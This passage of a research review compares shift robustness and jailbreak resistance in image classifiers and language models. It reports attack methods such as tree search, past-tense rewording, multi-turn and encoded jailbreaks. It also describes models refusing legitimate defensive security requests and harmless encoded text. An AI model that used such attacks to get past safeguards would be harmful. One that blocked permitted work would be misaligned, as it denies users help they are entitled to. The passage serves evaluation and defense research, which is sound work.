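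Two models from the testbed illustrate the first result. One is ShuffleNet, a small network with ordinary training, and the other is an adversarially trained ResNet50, a widely used mid-sized design. Both were about 60.5% accurate on ImageNet, and their values of ρ on ImageNetV2 differed by only a quarter of a point. Under attack, the adversarially trained model averaged about 57% accuracy and ShuffleNet about 16%.

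The correlation is low partly because nearly all the models were within about two points of the trend line on ImageNetV2. With so little variation, small measurement errors can hide a weak relationship. The result is therefore strong evidence against a large benefit from resisting attacks, but weaker evidence against a small one.

On other natural shifts the correlations were very different:

| Natural shift | Correlation with robustness to attack | Correlation with robustness to corruptions |
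|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | −0.05 | 0.24 |
| ObjectNet (household objects at odd angles) | −0.26 | −0.01 |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, sculptures and other renditions) | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Single video frames, two datasets | 0.30 and 0.36 | 0.61 and 0.52 |
| Worst of several neighboring video frames, same two datasets | 0.84 and 0.70 | 0.65 and 0.52 |

(Taori and colleagues calculated some of these coefficients twice, with differences of up to 0.07.)

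The high correlations in the last row come from a test of consistency, which counts a classifier as wrong on a video frame if it mislabels any of up to 20 similar frames around it. Adversarially trained models did better on this test than their accuracy on the starting frames predicted, by an average of 6.7 points on one dataset and 4.9 on the other. However, they usually weren't more accurate on it than the models they were based on. Among the ResNet50 versions, average τ was −8.5 points on the first dataset and −0.7 on the second. Adversarial training made their answers more stable from frame to frame but reduced their accuracy on the starting frames.

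This test resembles an attack because the frames differ only slightly and the score depends on the worst of them, so it amounts to a small search through natural pictures. Scores on single frames from the same videos involve no such search, and their correlations with resistance to attack were less than half as large on the first dataset and about half as large on the second. The strongest link in the whole testbed therefore involves a "new data" test that is partly a worst-case test.

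ImageNet-R is better evidence that defending against attacks can help with new data, because a painting of a dog differs from a photograph of one by much more than a slight alteration. Several adversarially trained models improved on both measures. The one with the highest effective robustness had a ρ of 22.7 points and a τ of 5.7, so it was more accurate on the renditions than its counterpart without adversarial training. Across all models, though, the correlation was only 0.30. Adversarial training can therefore help with a large natural shift, but a model's resistance to attack is a poor guide to whether it will. Moayeri and colleagues found that adversarial training can increase reliance on backgrounds, which would fit the negative correlation on ObjectNet, where objects appear in unfamiliar settings.

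Training on larger and more varied data was the only method that helped on several natural shifts, and the gains were small. In the best case on ImageNetV2, extra data reduced the loss of accuracy from 8.6 points to 7.5. One model trained on 300 times as much data was still slightly below the trend line.

### Test sets selected to fool an older model

Taori and colleagues also tested ImageNet-A, whose makers kept only natural photographs that a ResNet50 misclassified. It is analogous to a fixed set of attack prompts optimized against an earlier language model. Classifiers less accurate than a ResNet50 did little better than chance on ImageNet-A. Above that level, each additional point of accuracy on ImageNet came with at least eight points on ImageNet-A, so newer models quickly closed the gap between their accuracies on the two datasets.

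The same thing happened with Swag, a test of commonsense reasoning in text whose makers had filtered out questions that existing models could answer. The best model scored 59% when the test came out, and two months later a new model called BERT scored 86%. Such a rapid rise may show only that the new model doesn't make the same mistakes as the old one, and a search against the new model could still find many others.

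### CLIP: better on new pictures, worse under attack

In 2021 OpenAI introduced CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned pictures from the web. It classifies a picture by comparing it with written descriptions of the possible labels, without training on ImageNet's labels. It handled natural shifts far better than earlier classifiers, which typically lost about 12 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, while CLIP models lost about 6.

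Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*, compared CLIP models with standard ImageNet classifiers on natural shifts and under attack. The table gives the accuracy of the two ResNet50 versions. Each attack could change every pixel by up to 8/255.

| Test | Standard ResNet50 | CLIP ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet pictures | 76.1% | 59.9% |
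| ImageNet-R | 35.1% | 60.5% |
| Attack prepared on another model | 56.2% | 54.3% |
| Black-box attack on the target | 57.9% | 30.5% |
| Attack using the target's gradients | 0.1% | 0% |

CLIP was much more accurate on the renditions and much less accurate under the black-box attack, in which the attacker sends queries to the target and sees only its outputs. CLIP's lower starting accuracy explains some of this deficit, but not all of it. The gap between the models was 16 points on ordinary pictures and 27 under this attack. Put another way, the standard model kept about 76% of its ordinary accuracy and CLIP about 51%. (These shares are approximate, because the attacks used a random sample of 1,000 pictures.)

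The ranking depended on how the attacker worked. When Wang and colleagues prepared the altered pictures on a ResNet-152 and tested both models on them, CLIP kept about 91% of its ordinary accuracy and the standard model about 74%. The ResNet-152 is a larger relative of the standard model, so pictures that fool it may be more likely to fool the standard model than CLIP. A tester who used only these pictures could have concluded that CLIP was more robust in both senses. An attacker with access to the models' gradients defeated both almost completely, leaving no difference to measure.

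Broader training can also make new attacks possible. CLIP had learned to connect pictures with words, so it responded to words inside the pictures as well. When Wang and colleagues wrote the name of a wrong label on each picture, CLIP gave that label 40% of the time and the standard model 0.03% of the time.

CLIP's success on new pictures seems to come mainly from the variety of its training data. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested this by recovering the original captions of 463,622 ImageNet pictures and training a CLIP-style model on the pictures and captions. Because the pictures were no more varied than ImageNet's, the model could show whether learning from captions adds robustness by itself. It did not, and the model's robustness roughly followed the same trend as that of ordinary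 classifiers. This result fits the idea that failures on new inputs come from gaps in training coverage, though filling those gaps did not protect CLIP from attacks that search for its errors.

CLIP may have been trained on some of the test pictures, or on pictures much like them. Wang and colleagues removed test pictures that closely resembled ones in a known part of CLIP's training data. CLIP's accuracy fell on the remaining ImageNetV2 pictures but rose on a set of artificially restyled pictures. They could check only a fraction of the training data, so the size of the effect is unknown. If the overlap is large, CLIP's advantage comes partly from training on similar pictures, and the comparison exaggerates how separate the two kinds of robustness are.

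### Adding defenses to CLIP

*Double Visual Defense* (2025) reports that two methods of light adversarial fine-tuning, which briefly retrain a finished CLIP model on attacked pictures, reduced accuracy on ImageNet-A by about 45 and 50 points. The fine-tuned models still seemed to do well on ImageNet itself, so a test on familiar pictures would have missed most of the loss. A model trained adversarially on web-scale data from the start matched or beat ordinary CLIP models on unattacked pictures. The tradeoff may therefore depend on how broad the adversarial training data is, and training against attacks on a narrow set of inputs may reduce accuracy on others.

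*Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) audited 22 vision-language models and found a similar drawback. Adversarially fine-tuned CLIP models did worse than ordinary CLIP on naturally difficult photographs and on objects with misleading labels attached. A newer family, SigLIP2, did best overall, but the models differ in several ways, so the audit can't show why. It confirms that a defense against small pixel changes may not help with other difficult inputs and may even worsen performance on them.

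The ranking of models can also depend on how severe a shift is. *CNS-Bench* (2025) found this by testing more than 40 classifiers while gradually increasing the strength of changes to the pictures. A correlation at one level of severity may not hold at another.

### Resisting attacks on unfamiliar data

An attacker might start from a kind of request that the model's adversarial training didn't cover, such as one in Igala when all of that training was in English. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*, studied the image version of this problem with 706 adversarially trained classifiers. They attacked the classifiers on pictures that differed from the training data in 23 ways, and also on ordinary pictures with six methods not used in training.

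The defenses weakened in both cases. The figures below are the average number of percentage points by which accuracy under attack fell:

| Training data and attack used in training | Shifted pictures, familiar attack | Ordinary pictures, unfamiliar attacks |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 18 | 18 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ₂ | 20 | 42 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 27 | 22 |

Even so, accuracy under attack on familiar pictures predicted accuracy under the same attack on new ones well. For most of the picture shifts, a straight line explained more than 90% of the variation between models. Predictions across attack types were much less reliable. Resistance to one size or type of limit on pixel changes predicted resistance to another fairly well, with a line explaining more than 70% of the variation. But for some attacks that moved parts of the picture around, or that limited how much the picture appeared to change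 rather than how much its pixels changed, a line explained almost none of the variation.

Li and colleagues extended the trend lines to a hypothetical model with perfect robustness to attacks on familiar images. For ImageNet, they predicted that this model would be only 43% accurate under attack on shifted images. On foggy images, each ten-point gain in robustness on ordinary images came with a gain of about one point.

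None of these correlations shows that ordinary performance on new data predicts resistance to attack. When Li and colleagues compared accuracy without an attack to accuracy under attack on shifted pictures, they found no clear relationship on CIFAR-10 and only a weak one on ImageNet. They also tested two of the leading methods for handling corrupted pictures. One of the resulting models, CARD-Deck, is the clearest example in these comparisons of a model that handles new data well but does not resist attack. It averaged 83.5% accuracy on shifted CIFAR-10 pictures, but its accuracy under attack was 1% on ordinary pictures and 0.5% on shifted ones. A basic adversarially trained model scored 64.6% on shifted pictures without an attack, and its accuracy under attack was 49.4% on ordinary pictures and 30.2% on shifted ones.

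There was some evidence that a defense built for one purpose can help with another. A method designed to protect against unfamiliar attacks also raised accuracy under familiar attacks on shifted pictures, from 30.2% to 31.4%, though it lowered ordinary accuracy from 83.4% to 72.9%. Li and colleagues trained 519 of the 706 models themselves, which may have strengthened the correlations, since models with similar designs and training may follow a common trend more closely than independently developed ones.

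### Confining the attacker to natural-looking pictures

Pixel attacks usually produce pictures that no camera would take. Perhaps they succeed because these pictures fall outside the distribution of the classifier's training data, in which case adversarial failures would be an extreme form of distribution shift. This idea is hard to test with photographs because nobody can say exactly which pictures count as natural.

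Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, avoided the difficulty by generating their own pictures. Each one shows a curve, and the classifier must decide whether the curve crosses itself. A program draws the curve from a list of 1,200 numbers and works out the correct answer exactly. An attacker who changes only those numbers always gets a proper curve with a known label, whereas changing the pixels directly usually gives a picture that the program could not have drawn.

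Kindermans and Staats trained a classifier on 66 million curves, and it reached 98.75% accuracy on new ones. A pixel attack that people could barely see reduced its accuracy to 12.86%. When they confined the attack to the numbers used to generate each curve, the most damaging of nine attack sizes reduced accuracy only to 94.8%. Restricting the attacker to natural inputs therefore removed more than 90% of the errors. Many of the remaining errors involved curves that people would also find hard to judge, such as those that only just cross themselves.

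They then added random noise to the training pictures, so that pictures altered by the pixel attack no longer fell outside the training data. Accuracy under that attack rose to 92.84%, so covering the region where the attacker searched had removed most of the vulnerability. But even within that region, the attack still caused many more errors than random noise of the same size. The defense also weakened on larger pictures. When Kindermans and Staats doubled the height and width and doubled the attack size to match, accuracy fell to 88.52%. They expect the defense to protect even less well on real photographs, which have less reliable labels and far fewer training examples per kind of picture.

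Attacks on language models vary similarly. Some contain strings of apparently random characters, and others are fluent requests that a person might write. By analogy with the curves, garbled attacks would succeed mainly because they fall outside the training data, so training on similar strings or screening for them should help. Fluent attacks would then be rarer and mostly involve requests whose harmfulness is unclear.

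The second prediction fits the evidence on language models poorly. Andriushchenko and Flammarion got past GPT-4o's refusals by rewording harmful requests in the past tense, and the reworded requests were fluent and their harmful meaning stayed clear. The analogy is probably flawed because the curve classifier was trained on 66 million examples spread across everything its program could draw, whereas refusal training covers a small part of fluent language.

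Natural-looking pictures cause similar errors when training has covered them less densely. For one test in their audit, Jia and colleagues used an automated search over scene descriptions and an image generator to produce pictures of animals that a classifier would mislabel. The descriptions used ordinary details such as fog or an unusual posture, and the search had a success rate above 84%. CLIP models were only 38% accurate on the resulting pictures, with ten animals to choose from. The curve experiment therefore supports only the conclusion that attackers find few errors in regions that training has covered very thoroughly. Looking natural to a person is only a rough sign that an input lies in such a region.

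### Applying the method to refusals

Taori and colleagues' method would work for refusals with few changes. A tester would measure how often each of many models refuses familiar harmful requests, unfamiliar ones, and requests from an attacker with a fixed budget. The tester would then fit trend lines to models without special defenses and check whether the models above the trend line for unfamiliar requests are also above the one for attacks. The logit scale would be especially useful because refusal rates are often close to 100%.

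The image results suggest that a study of refusals should use more than one set of new requests, because the correlation with resistance to attack ranged from −0.26 to 0.84 depending on the natural shift. The attacks should adapt to each target, since the prepared attack on CLIP gave very different results from the black-box one. The models must also differ enough in how often they refuse new requests for a correlation to be detectable, and the classifiers barely differed enough on ImageNetV2.

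Over-refusal is a complication that image classifiers don't have. If some models in a comparison refuse more often in general, the two kinds of robustness will appear correlated even if nothing else connects them. The tester would therefore have to compare models with similar rates of over-refusal or adjust for the differences.

Comparing more image classifiers would not establish what the correlation would be for language models. Attackers using text aren't limited to small changes, unlike the attackers in these studies, who could alter pixels only slightly. An image classifier also has only one task, so these comparisons contain no equivalent of the competing objectives that Wei and colleagues proposed as a cause of jailbreaks.

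## Comparisons across language models, and what distorts them

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, compares three of Anthropic's language models under attacks of very different strength. Franco started from 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, ranging from fraud to child safety, and tried them on Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and the newer Claude Fable 5.1.

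The attacks cover several levels of the ladder of tests. Franco used one-shot persuasion, fixed templates that change every request in the same way, and tree search. Tree search tries several lines of attack, drops the unpromising ones and revises the rest based on the model's answers. An uncensored open model wrote the prompts for persuasion and tree search. When an automatic scorer flagged an answer as harmful, five judge models from different companies reviewed it, and Franco counted it only if at least four agreed.

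| Share of attempts ending in a harmful answer | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Tree search | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| One-shot persuasion, answered prompts only | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |
| Tree search, answered prompts only | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |

Tree search succeeded about 50 times as often as the fixed templates against Opus 4.8, and more than 100 times as often against Fable 5. A tester who used only the templates would have thought both models nearly perfect.

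The three models rank in the same order under persuasion and tree search, with Fable 5 the most robust and Fable 5.1 the least. This is weak evidence of a correlation, because two unrelated tests would rank three models in the same order one time in six, and the search results for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 differ by only 18 requests out of 7,826. The two tests also overlap, since about half of the successful searches against the Fable models needed only the first step, when the attacker had learned little or nothing from the target's answers.

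The ranking also changes with the topic. With persuasion and search combined, Fable 5.1 did worst on psychological manipulation, where 45.6% of attempts succeeded. Opus 4.8 did worst on phishing and ransomware (26.7%), and Fable 5 on misinformation (21.7%). A different mix of requests could therefore change the ranking. Franco sent no harmful requests in plain form, so the study compares kinds of attack and doesn't measure shift risk directly.

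### Leaving out unanswered prompts

The models often returned nothing. Opus 4.8 gave a non-empty answer to 91.0% of the persuasion and search attempts, Fable 5.1 to 76.4% and Fable 5 to 56.1%. When Franco recalculated the success rates using only answered prompts, the models' rates under search were nearly equal, but their rates under persuasion still differed by more than a factor of ten. Franco concludes that Fable 5's advantage under search comes largely from declining to answer, and that the real difference between the models is in how well they resist persuasion.

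The first half of that conclusion depends on treating a refusal as something separate from robustness. The overall success rate is a product:

$$\text{success over all attempts} = \text{share answered} \times \text{success among answered}$$

For tree search, the figures imply that Opus 4.8 answered about 84% of attempts and Fable 5 about 52%. Multiplying these shares by the success rates among answered attempts, 10.1% and 9.7%, gives the original rates across all attempts, 8.5% and 5.0%. An attacker cares about the rate across all attempts. If an empty response means that the model or a filter blocked the request, excluding it removes part of the defense being tested.

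Measuring success only among answered prompts leaves a different set of prompts for each model. Suppose one model answers 90 of 100 attacks and gives nine harmful answers. A second model behaves identically, except that it returns nothing to 40 of those 90 attacks, including four of the nine that succeeded against the first. It gives five harmful answers out of 50. Both models have a 10% success rate among answered prompts, but the second stopped nearly half of the attacks that succeeded against the first.

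The recalculation still helps show whether the refusals were selective. If most of the prompts the second model left unanswered had been attacks that would have worked, its rate among answered prompts would have fallen well below 10%. The near-equal search rates therefore suggest that Fable 5 left its additional unanswered prompts fairly indiscriminately, assuming that it would otherwise have behaved like Opus 4.8. Harmless requests would have tested this, but Franco sent only harmful ones.

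The persuasion result has a different weakness. Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months after the other two models and used a newer attacker model, which may have written better arguments. Franco replies that a stronger attacker should help every kind of attack about equally, whereas persuasion succeeded 18 times as often against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5, and search succeeded less than twice as often. But one-shot persuasion can't recover from a poor first prompt as a search can, so the attacker's skill may matter more for persuasion. The models evidently do differ, since a stronger attacker wouldn't cause search success on child-safety requests to fall from 10.2% with Fable 5 to 5.5% with Fable 5.1. But nobody can say how much of the persuasion gap comes from the models until someone attacks Fable 5 with the newer attacker.

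### Refusal without resistance

An experiment on older open models separates the two properties more clearly. *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2025) compares fine-tuned models, which had only imitated written examples of good answers, with preference-trained models, which had also learned from feedback on answers. The researchers asked the models plain harmful questions from several benchmarks, then attacked them with triggers, strings of text optimized against a particular model.

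Three of the fine-tuned models gave almost as few harmful answers to the plain questions as the preference-trained models did. But after 100 steps of optimization, the triggers had raised the share of harmful answers by at least 40 percentage points on the fine-tuned models, while they had not raised it on two preference-trained ones, Llama2-7B-Chat and Starling-7B-β. Most triggers that succeeded against a fine-tuned model also worked on harmful requests outside the set used to find them, including requests on other subjects.

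One of the fine-tuned models was a partial copy of Llama2-7B-Chat, which Meade and colleagues made by training the same base model on the original's answers to see whether it would inherit the original's resistance. On plain questions, the copy refused nearly as reliably as the original, and it gave fewer harmful answers on average than Starling. But triggers succeeded against it within the first few optimization steps.

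The reason the preference-trained models held up is less clear. Some of their developers had also employed people to attack them by hand, which may have helped. In the one controlled comparison, Meade and colleagues trained the same 1.3-billion-parameter model on the same data by each method, and attacks succeeded equally fast against both versions. The researchers suspect that the model or the dataset was too small for preference training to work well. The study is good evidence that a model can refuse plain requests without resisting attacks, but weaker evidence that preference training makes models resist them.

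### Benchmarks that score the same models twice

Measuring a correlation requires many more models. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025), a study for the industry consortium MLCommons, tested 39 open models on the same harmful requests with and without publicly known jailbreaks. With the jailbreaks, the average share of safe answers fell from 79.9% to 60.1%, and every model did worse.

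The benchmark also gives each model one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent. Under attack, 29 models dropped one grade, six dropped two and four kept their grade. Because most dropped by the same amount, the models that did better on plain requests mostly stayed ahead under attack, as far as such coarse grades can show. Goel and colleagues still grade the two properties separately, because they have seen systems that were strong in one but not the other. Their attacks were fixed prompts, so the pattern may not hold against an attacker who adapts to each model.

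A test of plain requests may not distinguish the models at all. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, sent 100 harmful requests to four small open models, which always chose the likeliest next word. All four had an attack success rate of 0%. Kapoor and colleagues then estimated the total probability of the harmful answers that each model could have given instead:

$$H(x)=\sum_{y\ \text{harmful}} p(y\mid x)$$

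Here *p*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model continues request *x* with the text *y*. There are too many possible texts to check them all, so the researchers followed only the most likely next words, up to a limited length. *H* is close to the chance of success on a single attempt in the repeated-attempt formula. It varied by two orders of magnitude across the four models, which the 0% scores had hidden.

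Even this finer measure did not predict how the models ranked under attack. On plain requests, *H* was 0.004 for two Qwen models and 0.211 for a Mistral model. Kapoor and colleagues then applied 18 fixed attack templates and took the highest value for each request. The Qwen models reached about 0.91 and the Mistral model 0.78, so the riskiest of the three on plain requests was the least risky under attack. Three models are too few to establish a general pattern, but they show that a low probability of harm on plain requests doesn't guarantee a low one after rewording.

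Which models appear robust can also depend on the attack. Cisco, which sells security products, tested 15 models with single-message attacks and attacks spread over a conversation. The success rate against OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rose from 2.7% with single messages to 24.7% in conversations, and against Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 18.1% to 73.4%. But against Amazon's Nova Lite, conversational attacks succeeded 34.7 percentage points less often than single messages. Settings matter too, since turning on reasoning in xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast lowered the success rate of conversational attacks by 44.8 points. A study could therefore find a strong correlation or none, depending on which attack it used and how it configured the models.

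The research group FAR.AI instead estimates how much an attacker would have to spend. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it reports searching for reliable ways to get models to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It found no universal jailbreak (one that works across many requests) that cost less than an estimated $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300.

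This is consistent with the 5.0% success rate of tree search against Fable 5. Franco counted isolated successes across many subjects, and on cybersecurity requests the same search succeeded only 0.6% of the time. FAR.AI's results also suggest that leading models now differ enough in resistance for a correlation to show up, but someone would still have to measure how often the same models refuse unfamiliar plain requests.

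### General capability as a common cause

If a larger study did find a correlation, general capability might explain it. A more capable model might be better at recognizing both unfamiliar harmful requests and disguised ones, even if training on either didn't improve the other. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined how closely scores on safety tests track capability. They combined 26 chat models' scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into the single weighted score that captured the most variation between models, about 71%. They then calculated the rank correlation between this score and each safety test, scored so that higher meant safer.

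| Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| ANLI (reasoning questions selected to fool older models) | 0.815 |
| AdvGLUE (language tasks with altered wording) | 0.655 |
| AdvGLUE++ (the same idea with stronger alterations) | 0.458 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | −0.314 |
| Jailbreaks from tree search | −0.428 |
| Optimized triggers | −0.284 |

The first three are static tests, written to make older models fail, and newer models have since surpassed those models. Ren and colleagues found the same split among image classifiers. Ordinary accuracy had a correlation of 0.979 with accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that an older classifier had mislabeled, and −0.418 with resistance to a gradient attack.

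Given these figures, capability is unlikely to produce a positive correlation between static tests and jailbreak resistance. If capability were the only link between two tests, their correlation would be roughly the product of their separate correlations with capability. For ANLI and tree search, that is 0.815 × −0.428, or about −0.35. More capable models would do better on one test and worse on the other for unrelated reasons, which a tester might mistake for a conflict between the two kinds of robustness. For example, a capable model may follow a complicated jailbreak that a weaker model can't understand, as the mismatched-generalization account would predict.

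The negative correlations are uncertain, though. With 26 models, a correlation must be about 0.39 in size to meet the conventional threshold for statistical significance, and only the tree-search correlation is that large. Ren and colleagues also sent every model the same prepared jailbreaks, so the scores don't measure how well each model resists attacks developed directly against it. The static tests measure whether models answer language problems correctly, which may have little to do with refusing unfamiliar harmful requests, though capability could still help with those refusals. A developer's overall effort on safety is another possible common cause, but these data can't test it.

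### Judges that misread answers

All these comparisons rely on a judge, usually another language model. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labeled 6,642 answers from four open models to direct harmful requests and four kinds of attack. Four widely used judge models did little better than guessing on a sample balanced between harmful and harmless answers. Their accuracy varied with the attack and with the model that gave the answer. One judge correctly judged only 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to direct requests and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model.

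The audit makes judges look less accurate than they are in ordinary use, because people labeled only answers that an additional judge had flagged as harmful. That left out the obvious refusals, which are easy to classify. But the flagged answers determine an attack's success rate, and people labeled about 78% of them harmless.

False alarms inflate the measured failure rate most when an attacker has many attempts. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers and the model never gives a harmful one. A test with one attempt per request would give a 1% failure rate, but by the repeated-attempt formula a test with 100 attempts would give about 63%. The judge's mistakes would make the model's adversarial risk look much larger than its shift risk, even though both are zero. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack that tries many random variations appeared to be the strongest,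 but it was the weakest once the success rates were corrected for false alarms.

The same problem may affect the 18-template test by Kapoor and colleagues. For three of their four models, the judge counted at least one answer to every harmful request as harmful, giving a success rate of 100%. But they collected 100 answers for each template, or 1,800 per request. If the judge had wrongly flagged one in every 500 harmless answers, false alarms alone would have produced a success rate of about 97%.

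Judge error could also explain much of the drop that Goel and colleagues measured. In a check on attacked prompts, their judge called 29.7% of safe answers unsafe and 17.1% of unsafe answers safe. If *t* is the true share of safe answers under attack, those error rates imply

$$0.601 = 0.703\,t + 0.171\,(1-t)$$

so *t* is about 0.81. That is almost the same as the 79.9% measured without attacks. The judge must have behaved differently on plain requests, because with these error rates even a perfectly safe model would score only 70.3%. The check used fewer than a thousand examples and may not represent all 39 models, so the jailbreaks could still have had a large effect. But the 20-point drop combines their effect with a change in the judge's accuracy, and the published averages don't separate the two.

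Judges can also miss harmful answers, which makes a model look more robust to attack than it is. When Franco read a sample of Fable 5.1's confirmed failures, about a fifth opened with a refusal, a warning or an educational framing and then gave the harmful content. A judge that relied on the opening would have marked them safe. Franco's panel read the full answers, but it saw only those the first scorer had flagged, so the reported attack success rates are probably too low.

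Using several judges helps less than it might seem. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found harmful requests on which judges were almost unanimous and consistently wrong. The voting rule can also change how models rank. In Franco's study, Fable 5 was the most robust model under every rule. The least robust was Opus 4.8 when two votes were enough to count an answer as harmful, and Fable 5.1 when the rule required three or more.

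Random errors also weaken the measured correlation between two tests. If *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the shares of the variation in each test's scores that reflect real differences between models, then

$$r_{\text{measured}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_1R_2}$$

If the true correlation between the two kinds of robustness were 0.8 and noise made up half the variance in each test's scores, the measured correlation would be only 0.4. Errors that both tests share raise the measured correlation instead. If a judge consistently misreads one model's style, that model will score too low or too high on both tests, and the two kinds of robustness will seem more closely related than they are.

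### Encoded requests without harmless controls

Some tests encode harmful requests and count how many the model refuses. A high refusal rate might mean that the model recognized the harm, or that it refuses anything encoded. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two by sending 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on similar themes. They sent the requests first as plain text and then encoded by replacing letters with look-alike characters.

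| Model | Plain text: harmful refused / harmless refused | Encoded: harmful refused / harmless refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% / 10% | 99% / 99% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92% / 11% | 91% / 30% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95% / 16% | 93% / 48% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% / 1% | 91% / 63% |

All four models did well at refusing harmful encoded requests, but Llama refused harmless ones just as often, so its refusals no longer depended on harm. Zhang and colleagues measure this dependence with the harm gap, the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the rate for harmless ones. The encoding reduced Llama's gap from 82 percentage points to zero, while Qwen kept a gap of 61 points. Llama kept a gap of 18 points under a second encoding, so the gap disappeared completely for only one combination of model and encoding.

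Encoded-prompt tests usually put the request inside a template explaining that the text is encoded, and the template itself can cause refusals. When Zhang and colleagues used the template with ordinary, unencoded text, Llama's refusal rate on harmless requests rose from 10% to 83%. Qwen's barely changed.

Without harmless controls, a test overstates how well models recognize encoded harm and hides differences between them. The four models' refusal rates for harmful requests differed by up to 57 percentage points in plain text but only 8 under the encoding, a narrow range that makes a correlation across models hard to detect. Mistral appeared to become safer under attack, refusing 91% of encoded harmful requests but only 38% of plain ones.

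The same flaw can make an improvement look like a decline. Tülu's developers released versions of the model from successive stages of training. From the first stage to the last, the share of encoded harmful requests that the model refused fell from 99% to 94%, but the harm gap under the encoding grew from 20 to 46 points because the model refused far fewer harmless requests.

Franco's fixed templates included encodings, so their success rates of 0.17% and 0.04% may partly reflect blanket refusal of strange-looking text. Blanket refusal stops the attack, and few ordinary users send encoded text, so a developer might accept refusing some harmless messages. But it would give no reason to expect the model to refuse an unfamiliar harmful request in plain English.

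### Refusals that follow the wording

A model may also refuse because a request sounds like a harmful one. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, studied 2,390 legitimate defensive requests from a competition in which student teams defend computer networks against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 30.5% of the requests containing terms such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% of the rest. The two groups contained different requests, so differences in the tasks may explain some of the gap.

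Individual keywords explain only a small part of the refusals. The reported rates imply that about one request in 20 contained such a term, and that those requests accounted for roughly one refusal in eight. Campbell and colleagues also tried to predict which requests the models would refuse, scoring each predictor by its chance of ranking a refused request above an answered one (guessing gives 0.5). A predictor using keywords and claims of authorization scored 0.572, while one using a numerical representation of the whole request's meaning scored 0.827. The models seem to have learned a broad category of dangerous-sounding requests that includes much legitimate security work.

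The models refused more often when requests mentioned authorization, such as being on the defending team (21.8%), than when they didn't (11.6%). When Campbell and colleagues reworded the authorized requests to remove those statements, refusals fell to 13.7%. They suggest that models may have learned to associate claims of authorization with jailbreaks, because attackers often make the same claims. If so, some resistance to attack comes from treating these claims as suspicious, even though honest users also need to make them.

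Sensitivity to wording can make the gap between shift robustness and adversarial robustness look too large or too small. If the "new" harmful requests use familiar alarming vocabulary, a model will refuse most of them, and the test will overstate how well the model handles new requests in bland wording. An attacker may then succeed just by rewriting the requests in neutral language, which widens the apparent gap. Fixed attack prompts full of telltale jailbreak phrases have the opposite effect, because a model can refuse them for those phrases and appear more robust to attack than it is. A fairer comparison would include new harmful requests that are blandly worded but not optimized against the model, along with harmless requests that sound dangerous.

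## Training experiments that change one kind of robustness

Finished models differ in too many ways for comparisons between them to show whether improving one kind of robustness improves the other. Training copies of one model on different data tests this more directly. Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024) ran an early such experiment in *WILDTEAMING at Scale*, using Llama 2 7B, a small open model that is now several generations old.

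Jiang and colleagues built WildJailbreak, a dataset with four kinds of prompt. Direct harmful requests ask for something harmful in plain words. Disguised harmful requests wrap those requests in jailbreaks, which a language model wrote using tactics found in logs of real chatbot conversations. The other two kinds are harmless prompts that resemble the direct and the disguised requests. The researchers removed the refusals from a general training set of about 300,000 examples, added different parts of WildJailbreak, and trained a copy of the model on each mixture. The table gives the attack success rates.

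| Safety data in training | Direct requests | Disguised requests | Human-written jailbreaks from another source |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 66.0% |
| Direct prompts only | 1.9% | 57.5% | 43.7% |
| Disguised prompts only | 20.8% | 2.5% | 16.0% |
| Both | 3.1% | 1.7% | 14.0% |

Training on direct requests nearly eliminated failures on those requests but reduced failures on disguised ones by only 19%. Training on disguised requests carried over much better, reducing failures on direct ones by 65%. The way the data was made probably explains part of the difference, because each disguised request contains a direct one. A model trained on disguised requests therefore still learns about the same harmful subjects, while a model trained only on direct requests never sees a disguise.

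The harmless prompts also mattered. When Jiang and colleagues trained on disguised harmful prompts without the harmless ones, the model refused 54.8% of harmless disguised prompts, compared with 2.8% when training included them. It was also worse at refusing other kinds of harmful prompts. Direct requests succeeded 32.1% of the time instead of 20.8%, and human-written jailbreaks succeeded 44.3% of the time instead of 16.0%. The model had apparently learned to refuse text that looked like WildJailbreak's disguises, which helps little against direct requests or jailbreaks in another style.

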